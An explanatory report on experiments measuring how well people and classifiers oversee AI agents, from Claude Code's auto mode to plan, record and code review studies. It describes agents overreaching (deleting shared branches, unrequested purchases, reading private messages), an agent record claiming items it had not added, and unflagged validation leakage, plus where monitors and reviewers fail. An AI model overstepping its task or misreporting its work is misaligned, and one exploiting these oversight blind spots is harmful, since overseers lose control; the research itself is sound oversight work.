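Claude Code used to ask users for approval by default before it ran a command or edited a file. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a classifier, a separate AI system, makes most of these approval decisions. To compare the two approaches, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and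 the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 937 (89 percent). Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session.

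The fall from 17 to 5 percent is weaker evidence of approval fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the fastest clickers. Randomizing when the swap happened would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing.

### What a person would add to the classifier

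Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. These counts are enough to rebuild the full table. Testers blocked 143 commands in total and the classifier blocked 937, so both blocked the same 137 (143 − 6, or 937 − 800).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
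| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a person or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the classifier alone. People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5 percent. If people's errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of these commands, matching their overall rate of 13.6 percent. The errors therefore seem to be correlated, perhaps because some commands looked harmless to both. Six is a small count, but even the upper end of the margin of error, about 11 percent, is below 13.6 percent. The margin would be wider if the study used a few commands many times, which readers can't check because Anthropic has not published the commands.

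The correlation matters less here than the low human catch rate. If the two had made independent errors, they would have stopped about 953 commands together, only ten more than they did. A reviewer who caught 60 percent of what the classifier missed would have added about 70.

The result also depends on whether the classifier or a person makes the final decision. If the classifier could only flag commands for people to decide on, and people decided as they did in this test, they would have stopped only the 137 commands that both they and the classifier blocked. Auto mode leaves the final decision to users in some cases. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Users may well take a rare request that follows a block more seriously than one of many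 routine prompts, but the experiment did not test this.

No tester worked with the classifier, so the 6 extra catches are a poor guide to how a combined system would perform. People might skim actions that a classifier has already checked, or they might read more carefully because they see fewer requests.

### Weaknesses of the coding test

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. A programmer who could lose a week of work might read a deletion command more closely. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, so the direction of the bias is unclear. It's also unclear how much the testers knew about shell commands, since Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as developers in the caption on its chart.

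Swapping the text may have made the classifier's job easier. When a real agent does something dangerous, it is usually part of the task, so the action appears to have some justification. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives the example of a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent began deleting branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only local copies. In most of the misses Anthropic examined for the post, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An inserted command probably came with less apparent consent. In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues ran a harder test of auto mode, using ambiguous cases, which they report in *Measuring the Permission Gate*.

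The biggest gap is that Anthropic published no false alarm rate for the testers, so it is unclear whether they could tell dangerous commands from harmless ones at all. Claude Code's users reject about 3 percent of permission prompts in ordinary use. If the testers rejected harmless prompts about as rarely, they could tell the difference to some extent, but that is a guess. For the classifier, the March post reports a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff. That figure comes from an earlier version of the classifier and different data, so it can't replace the rate missing from the August comparison.

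Anthropic also had a stake in the result. It announced the new default in the same post, and the product it sells is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. This is a reason to want an independent replication, but it does not make the counts wrong. The difference between 14 and 89 percent is too large for most of these weaknesses to reverse.

The company qualified the claim in March, writing that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people review those changes far more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts.

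### Everyday tasks and a higher catch rate

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people can do much better. In this preregistered experiment, run in the same month as Anthropic's announcement, 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated personal assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request.

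Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

- In the step-by-step group (34 people), participants approved or refused every action.
- In the filtered group (44 people), an AI model had decided in advance which actions could run automatically. It sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- In the rules group (35 people), participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

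The step-by-step group blocked 59.6 percent of overreaching actions and mistakenly blocked 5.9 percent of necessary ones. The filtered group blocked 53.9 percent of overreaching actions. In the rules group, participants and their rules together blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions, or 39.6 percent. After adjustment, the rules group's rate was 20.1 percentage points below the step-by-step group's (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points below the filtered group's. Only the difference from the step-by-step group remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

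The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that these rules referred to them. Before the task, participants had also said that an assistant should never take certain actions unasked. When asked to approve those actions, they did so in 24 of 56 cases.

Yan can't explain why the rules group approved so much. The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because people who had chosen "never" did not see those requests, leaving more permissive people to answer them. This can't fully explain the result, since the group also let through more overreach overall. Recruitment also wasn't fully random, because Yan added participants to the rules group after the first round. The result was similar in the original randomised sample, but that sample had only 16 people in the rules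 group.

In an exploratory breakdown, participants in the step-by-step group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 percent. Thirty of those approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. Excluding that call, the approval rate falls to 32 percent. Participants were most suspicious of a public post announcing that the user was travelling, which 7 of 34 approved.

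### Why the two catch rates differ

People caught about 60 percent of overreach in Yan's step-by-step group and 14 percent of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Low stakes alone can't explain the difference, because Yan's participants had nothing to lose either. Two other differences should have made Yan's participants do worse. They had less technical expertise, and the actions they had to object to were often merely unrequested, whereas Anthropic describes its commands as clearly dangerous.

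The participants' role seems more important. Yan told them to make decisions as if they were supervising a new assistant, and the approvals were the whole task. Anthropic's testers were in a coding session, where a permission prompt interrupts other work. Yan's participants had also just answered eight questions, several about an assistant that spends money, deletes records or reads messages without being asked. Many of them must have learned from these questions what to look for.

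Overreach was also common in Yan's study, at 7 of 18 actions, while each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many routine prompts. The experiments on rare targets suggest that rarity alone would raise the miss rate. Yan's sessions were also short, with the step-by-step group averaging 142 seconds for all 18 decisions, or about 8 seconds each, so fatigue had little time to build up.

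Finally, Yan described every action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, whereas a coding agent's prompt often shows only a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run the script setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. This explanation is limited because Anthropic's commands were supposed to be recognisably dangerous to someone who read their text and knew the commands.

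*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment that partly isolates the effect of information. It asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four interfaces. The first showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as which file the agent would send. The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the third, but connected the earlier steps to their combined effect in a single statement.

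Earlier steps matter because a harmless-looking action can complete something the user has forbidden. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

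| | Share of requests that were bad | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, coding session | One per session | 13.6% | Not published | Not published |
| Yan, step-by-step approval | 39% | 59.6% | 5.9% | About 8 seconds (mean) |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 50% | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds (median) |
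| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 50% | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds (median) |
| Hossain and colleagues, connected evidence | 50% | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds (median) |

Even the plainest interface produced a catch rate more than three times Anthropic's 13.6 percent. Poor information is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic's rate was low. The rarity of dangerous commands and the distraction of other work are more likely explanations. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people differed. A firmer answer would require repeating the same coding session and changing one condition at a time, such as the number of dangerous commands.

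Better information seemed to improve people's judgement, not only make them more suspicious. People with the fullest interface caught 76 percent of unsafe requests and refused 14 percent of safe ones. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, if they had been no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones than people with the plainest interface, they would have had to refuse about 29 percent of safe requests to catch as many unsafe ones. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Connecting the facts added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain was uncertain, with a 95 percent credible interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7.

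Participants took about twice as long with either of the fuller interfaces as with the plainest one, and rated both as much more demanding. In a stream of 1,000 actions a day, 2 of them harmful, moving from the plainest interface to connected evidence would stop 0.6 more harmful actions a day, but would add almost five hours of reading and about 58 false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, the same change would stop about 31 more, with the same extra reading time. These figures assume that the catch rates hold when harmful actions are rare, which Hossain and colleagues doubt.

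The fullest interface, which showed the connected evidence, did no better than the plain log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such unsafe requests with each. The numbers are small, but a single sentence may leave out too much when data has passed through several files.

### Asking less often

Yan's filtered group is a small test of the idea that people judge requests better when they get fewer of them. Its participants saw 10 requests instead of 18, and 7 of the 10 were overreach. They also knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of, so every request was a hint that something might be wrong. Yet they blocked slightly less overreach than participants who saw all 18. Chance could explain the difference between groups of this size, but the results showed no sign of the large improvement that the idea predicts.

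This doesn't refute the idea, because 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much. It suggests that a shorter list helps mainly by reducing fatigue, and that a company whose reviewers see only a few requests a day would gain little from shortening it further. Reviewers who answer hundreds of prompts could benefit much more. The worked example's rise in the catch rate from 14 to 60 percent therefore still lacks experimental support.

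Fewer requests save some effort, but not in proportion to the drop in requests. The rules group saw an average of 10.9 requests but spent 129 seconds on rules and requests together, compared with 142 seconds for the step-by-step group, and the difference was not statistically reliable. The time spent setting up rules would matter less over weeks of use.

Well-placed checks during a task can save time compared with a single check at the end. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. In one version, participants checked the work only when the agent had finished. In the other, the agent also stopped for checks at points calculated to minimise the expected total time, based on the agent's error rate and the time needed to check and redo work. The second version reduced the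 average time by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81 percent of participants preferred it.

The extra checks saved time by catching mistakes before the agent built on them. They cut the time by about 29 percent when the error came early in the task, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The study measured how quickly people and the agent reached a correct result, but not how often people caught dangerous actions. It still shows that the cost of delay in the net benefit formula can be negative for ordinary errors, because checking can take less time than redoing the work.

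### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

In the experiments described so far, the bad request came from the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied websites designed to mislead both the agent and its supervisor. A dark pattern is a design that manipulates users, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data or an extra item that a shop adds to their basket unasked. The researchers built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people completed the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, on the other eight.

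The supervision was partly simulated. Participants watched recordings of Operator at work and could pause them. Letting a recording continue counted as approval, and skipping it counted as disagreement. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's decision could change a result by about nine percentage points.

According to the paper's text, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. But in its table of results, they did better as supervisors in ten tasks, the same in four and worse in two. On a simple average across tasks, participants avoided 72 percent of the manipulations alone and 85 percent as supervisors. The share rose from 33 to 80 percent for the pre-ticked boxes, but fell from 40 to 25 percent when a site misled people into thinking they had to register an account.

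Some of this improvement probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator alone in the first part of the study, it avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, participants could avoid the 11 by letting the recording play. In the five tasks where the agent would have asked them to decide, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for people working alone. Almost half of the manipulations therefore still succeeded in the tasks where approval mattered.

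The researchers attribute much of the benefit to caution, because participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Ending the task protects people from manipulation even if they haven't noticed it. The same caution would also stop agents on websites without dark patterns, but every site in the study contained one, so the researchers could not count these false alarms.

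Supervision also had drawbacks that the avoidance rates don't measure. Participants tended to look only at what the agent was doing, which the researchers call attentional tunnelling. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of the supervised tasks, compared with 59 percent of the tasks they did alone. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags and noticed only when revisiting the site that the bags might be too small.

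The screen, which showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, added to the mental effort. Eight participants described switching between the two and often missing actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. People also felt less in control when the agent picked one of several reasonable products without asking. They were happy to let it fill in forms but wanted to make the decisions about money themselves.

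When the agent explicitly asked for approval, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined the proposed action and then confirmed it. Between requests, they mostly accepted the agent's choices unless something surprised them. An approval request can therefore bring a supervisor's attention back to the agent, but by then the agent has already narrowed the options, and the request may not show which ones the agent excluded.

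## Experiments on checking an agent's plans, records and finished work

An approval request shows a reviewer one action. A reviewer can also check the agent's plan before it starts, the record of its steps, or the finished result, and an error that is not visible in one of these can be visible in another. In one experiment, agents had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium instead of day tickets. The plan was correct: look up the prices, add them up and compare. But in 6 of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and used an estimate. The result was still a plausible sum of money, and only the record showed that the agent had estimated. The person in charge noticed in only 3 of those 6 attempts.

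### Reviewing the plan

A plan is the easiest thing to review, because it is short and the agent has not yet done anything that someone would have to undo. But a plan can't include problems that the agent meets only later, such as a missing price, and people may accept it because it reads well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment that gave participants different degrees of control over a simulated agent's planning and execution. It warns that they may easily have overlooked convincing but wrong steps.

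*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a well-chosen question makes people more critical. The 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analysing a set of product reviews, with an AI system that produced both a plan and a draft. Before they could review the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

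The question about assumptions reduced overreliance (accepting AI output that should have been rejected) the most, without increasing mental effort. Adding the what-if question gave no further benefit and may have done harm. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its staff would probably pick the wrong one. The experiment covered only writing, where a bad plan does less damage than it could in tasks such as managing a database.

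### Reading the record of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use an agent's record. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web, runs code and keeps a written list of its steps with screenshots.

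In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, listing all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and the aquarium calculation. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, people and agent together got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong, including 10 of the 12 aquarium calculations. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website but decided to trust it anyway. Because the agent wrote the record, its mistakes could also appear there. Another participant believed an entry saying that the agent had added three items to the order, although the basket contained two.

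The second study tried three shorter displays of a finished task: a flowchart of the steps, a written summary linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52 percent with the summary and 65 percent with the checklist. The checklist also took about two minutes longer per task. The study used different tasks for each display, so the differences may partly reflect task difficulty. The participants' written reasons are more informative, as people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps seemed reasonable, and a flowchart draws attention to the steps.

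For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the percentages and averages in the paper.

| | Ordinary record | New interface |
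|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| All correct judgements | 35 of 48 (72.9%) | 37 of 48 (77.1%) |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

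The new interface did not raise the catch rate. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People seemed to find errors faster, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that effect includes zero. Confidence rose among people who accepted wrong answers, but the interval for that effect only just excludes zero.

The checklist may explain the misplaced confidence. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement got a green tick whenever the agent reported meeting it, even if the agent had not. Participants could also search the web, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

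Wu, Wang and colleagues had more success with a graph of the agent's steps in *From Review to Reuse* (2026). Their software turned a finished run into a diagram of actions and the data passing between them. With the diagram, 20 regular users of agents understood the run better and detected more errors than they did without it. This is compatible with the poor result for flowcharts, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared a flowchart with other summaries, while Wu and colleagues compared a graph with no graph. Participants in the graph study succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence, so the graph may have helped by showing them what to compare.

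Helping people read an agent's record faster is easier than helping them judge its work better. Eight people who tried the interface in *AgentGUI* (2026) answered questions about an agent's record in 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds on a standard dashboard. The questions covered things like how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, so someone could answer them all correctly and still accept a wrong result.

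The evidence that a reviewer needs is often in the record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that 72 percent of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure occurred. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on it. A perfectly attentive reader could therefore have spotted unused warning signs in about 63 percent of the failures. No people took part in that analysis, and a person reading a long record would not know in advance which line mattered.

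### Checking finished work for hidden defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied the steps reviewers take between receiving faulty work and repairing it. Thirty-six people, most with intermediate programming skills, used a coding agent to write six short Python functions in two rounds of three. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that, in each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that the automatic checks caught, and one had a defect that they missed. The researchers noted in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent before handing the function over.

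In one task, a sensible test could miss the defect. The function had to total each member's charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges, but the agent's version ignored refunds too. If a reviewer tested it with a $50 charge and a cancelled $20 charge, it would correctly return $50. Testing it with a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal the defect, because it would return $50 instead of zero, but a reviewer would think of that test only after asking what could go wrong with refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to check its work would not necessarily reveal it.

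There were 71 usable attempts at functions with hidden defects, and the researchers recorded how far each one got.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 attempts) | Round 2 (35 attempts) | Total (71 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
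| Repaired it by this route | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Repaired it by any route | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Participants repaired 39 percent of the hidden defects. Laziness explains few of the failures, since people relied on the required checks alone in only six attempts. In 29 of the 43 failures, the person had not examined any risk specific to the task. In five, the person tested for a plausible problem that was not there. In another five, the test exposed the defect but the person did not realise what the output meant. In the last four, the person recognised the defect but failed to fix it.

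The repair rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. People interpreted their evidence better, though they did not check more often. In the first round, 11 of the 15 people who exposed a defect recognised it, compared with 19 of 20 in the second. The improvements in recognition and repair were statistically significant after the researchers accounted for differences between tasks. The improvement in choosing relevant tests could have been due to chance.

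Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three functions had performed, and some said this made them check more carefully. Everyone received this feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice. Still, the result gives companies that run seeded tests a reason to try showing reviewers what they missed, which would add almost no cost.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 failures, they gave a rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 for their confidence that the function met every requirement. Time was a better guide. Attempts that ended in a repair took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the others. This somewhat supports IMDA's suggestion to track response times. However, finding a defect creates extra work, so these figures are not evidence that making reviewers slow down would help them find more defects.

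More skilled programmers also repaired more of the hidden defects. Beginners repaired 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Repair rates varied even more between defects. Participants repaired the refund defect in 9 of 12 attempts, but repaired a timetable function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in only 1 of 12. The overall catch rate of 39 percent therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

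A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants repaired a hidden defect in 12 of 24 attempts when it came immediately after a function that had failed its checks, and in 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Only six people made those 11 attempts, so the result is worth testing in a larger study but is not yet strong enough to base review design on.

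### Deciding when to check

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which found that checks during a task saved time, a mathematical model decided when people should check. The researchers first watched eight people use three existing agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and processing invoices. When something went wrong, people usually went through the same cycle:

1. They confirmed whether the latest result matched what they wanted.
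2. If it did not, they diagnosed the problem by going through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one.
3. They corrected the agent by telling it what to change.
4. The agent redid the work from that step onwards.

The model calculates the expected time for this cycle for each possible position of the next check and chooses the position with the lowest total. Every check takes the time needed to confirm the result. If the result is right, the agent continues. If it is wrong, the total also includes the time to inspect each step up to the first error, give the correction and redo the affected steps. The model weights each possibility by its probability and assumes that one wrong step makes all later steps wrong.

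For a small example, suppose an agent has two steps and gets each one right 80 percent of the time. Confirming a result takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5 and redoing a step takes 60. The agent's first attempt and the time to explain corrections add the same amount under either schedule, so they can be left out. Let *R* be the expected time once the person has verified step 1 and only step 2 remains:

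R = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + R), so R = 28.75 seconds

If the person checks only at the end, there is a 20 percent chance that step 1 was wrong and the agent must redo both steps. There is a 16 percent chance that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. The expected time *E* is:

E = 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 120 + E) + 0.16 × (10 + 60 + R), so E = 63.5 seconds

If the person also checks after step 1, the expected time *C* is:

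C = 10 + 0.8 × R + 0.2 × (5 + 60 + C), so C = 57.5 seconds

The extra check saves 6 seconds on average. But if the agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, checking only at the end is faster, taking 21.3 seconds compared with 27.9 for checking after both steps. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a 16-step image-editing task, the model put a check after nearly every step when the agent was right 70 percent of the time or less, and only at the end when it was right 99 percent of the time.

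Compared with a single check at the end, the model's schedule reduced the average time by 17 percent for shopping, 16 percent for the cooking game and 7 percent for image editing. The agent's work took up most of the total time, so the biggest saving came from having less to redo. Each check also took 38 percent less time, because people had only the latest steps to consider. The researchers compared other schedules, such as checks at random points, only in simulations.

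The schedule suits agents that make many mistakes. The simulated agents got between 87.5 and 93 percent of steps right, so they would finish only about a third of tasks without an error. A person checking more reliable agents would see errors less often, and the experiments on rare targets suggest that this would make the errors easier to miss.

The model also assumes that a person who checks a wrong result always recognises it and finds the first wrong step. The eight people in the preliminary study missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and participants in the other experiments missed far more. Missing an error in the middle of a task could be worse than not checking for it, because the model then treats all earlier steps as verified and the person never returns to them. The only downside the model counts is time. Zhou and colleagues suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however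 reliable the agent is, which is close to what IMDA and the six cyber security agencies recommend.

### Pointing reviewers to the decisions that matter

If people can't read everything, software could show them where to look. To test this, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 300 software-engineering cases in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* Some cases contain behaviour the written requirements never mentioned, and others contain changes that break a requirement but pass the existing tests. The rest come from real conversations in which a user later objected to something the agent had done. An AI monitor is given the conversation up to that point and must identify the decision the user should verify, with the evidence for it.

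The benchmark scored eight AI models as monitors but no human reviewers. People only checked the reference answers. The results therefore concern whether software can find the right decision, not whether a person who sees it will judge it well.

The researchers also tested grouping related evidence into a graph before the monitor reads it, which helped on most measures. In the real conversations, the best monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 61 of 100 cases, so a reviewer who checked only the cited evidence would often miss the relevant evidence.

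False alarms were a serious problem for some models. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna with the graph flagged 94 percent of conversations that contained a decision worth raising and 84 percent of those that did not, so a reviewer would learn little from its flags. GLM-5.3 was far more selective, flagging 54 and 16 percent, but it missed almost half of the decisions worth raising.

Sun and colleagues also ran the coding agent Codex on five research tasks, once with their review system and once without. With the system, Codex disclosed problems that it did not mention otherwise, such as training data that included samples from the validation set. These were single runs on cases chosen to contain known problems. The next step would be to give the system's warnings to people and count how many bad decisions they reject, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' checklist also pointed people to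 relevant evidence but did not change their catch rate.

### Which kinds of review look most promising

These experiments suggest that giving reviewers a specific question to answer works better than giving them more to read. Asking reviewers about assumptions reduced overreliance on plans, and most of the people who repaired hidden defects had first tested a risk specific to the task. Comparing the agent's account with an independent source, such as the actual shopping basket, also looks more useful than reading a tidier version of that account. Checks along the way save time on long tasks with frequent errors. Requiring agents to keep complete records makes such reviews possible, but also requiring reviewers to note what they tested, and against what, would provide better evidence that a review took place.

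This evidence is thin. Apart from the two experiments on reviewing plans, the user studies had between 8 and 48 participants, often technology workers or members of a university. Most tasks lasted minutes, and participants had little to lose. Errors were also far more common than a company would tolerate. Half of the answers in the interface experiment and two-thirds of the functions in the coding experiment were wrong. The catch rates of 54 and 39 percent could overstate the share of errors people would catch when errors are rare, or understate the share experts would catch in work they know well and must answer for.

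## Studies of people reviewing AI advice in medicine, hiring and public services

Most of the evidence on human review comes from studies of people judging one recommendation at a time, because experiments with agents are new and mostly small. A doctor sees a suggested diagnosis, or a recruiter sees a grade for a job applicant, and decides whether to follow it. These studies go back to the 1990s. One tested more than a thousand professionals, and others followed real patients.

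The findings should apply best to approval requests, where a person also accepts or refuses a single proposal. They are less informative about supervising a long task. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's supervisor also has to keep track of its plan, current state and earlier actions, which someone reviewing a single diagnosis does not have to do. Doctors and recruiters also usually have some evidence of their own, such as a scan or an application, whereas an agent often supplies both the proposal and the evidence for it.

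### A computer aid in a simulated cockpit

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the best-known early experiment, which compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. The participants were 80 undergraduates who took part for course credit. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the same experiment in more detail. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, reports a separate experiment with professional pilots.

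Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

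Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six events that it did not flag, compared with 3 percent for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the instruments on the same screen contradicted it. Psychologists call missing an event in this way an omission error and following a wrong instruction a commission error.

The aid still improved the students' overall score. In this table, the middle row is calculated from the other two.

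| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses where it worked and about 6 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event. The abstract of the 1999 article reports only that people without the aid did better at monitoring, which is true of the events where the aid failed but not of all events combined.

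The 3 percent figure probably overstates how well unaided students did, because any button press, even a wrong one, counted as noticing the event. That rule applied to both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them.

Professionals made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes trials in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They later said that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

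Omission errors matter for agents that decide when to ask for approval. A person who expects the agent to flag every problem may stop looking for problems, as the students did when they expected the aid to announce every event.

### When overriding the AI makes the result worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments on human-AI decisions, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well they did together. The meta-analysis compares results across tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, with a correction for small samples.

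People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on this scale, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On the measures the researchers used, it would on average have been better to use only the stronger of the two.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both, by 0.46, where people were better, but did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54, where the AI was better. The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 on tasks where people chose between set options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as text or an image, although that gain could be due to chance.

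In one experiment included in the analysis, people did several tasks with AI systems of equal accuracy. The AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73 percent accuracy, people alone managed 55 percent, and people with the AI's advice reached 69 percent. On bird photographs, the AI again scored 73 percent, but people alone scored 81 percent and people with its advice scored 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

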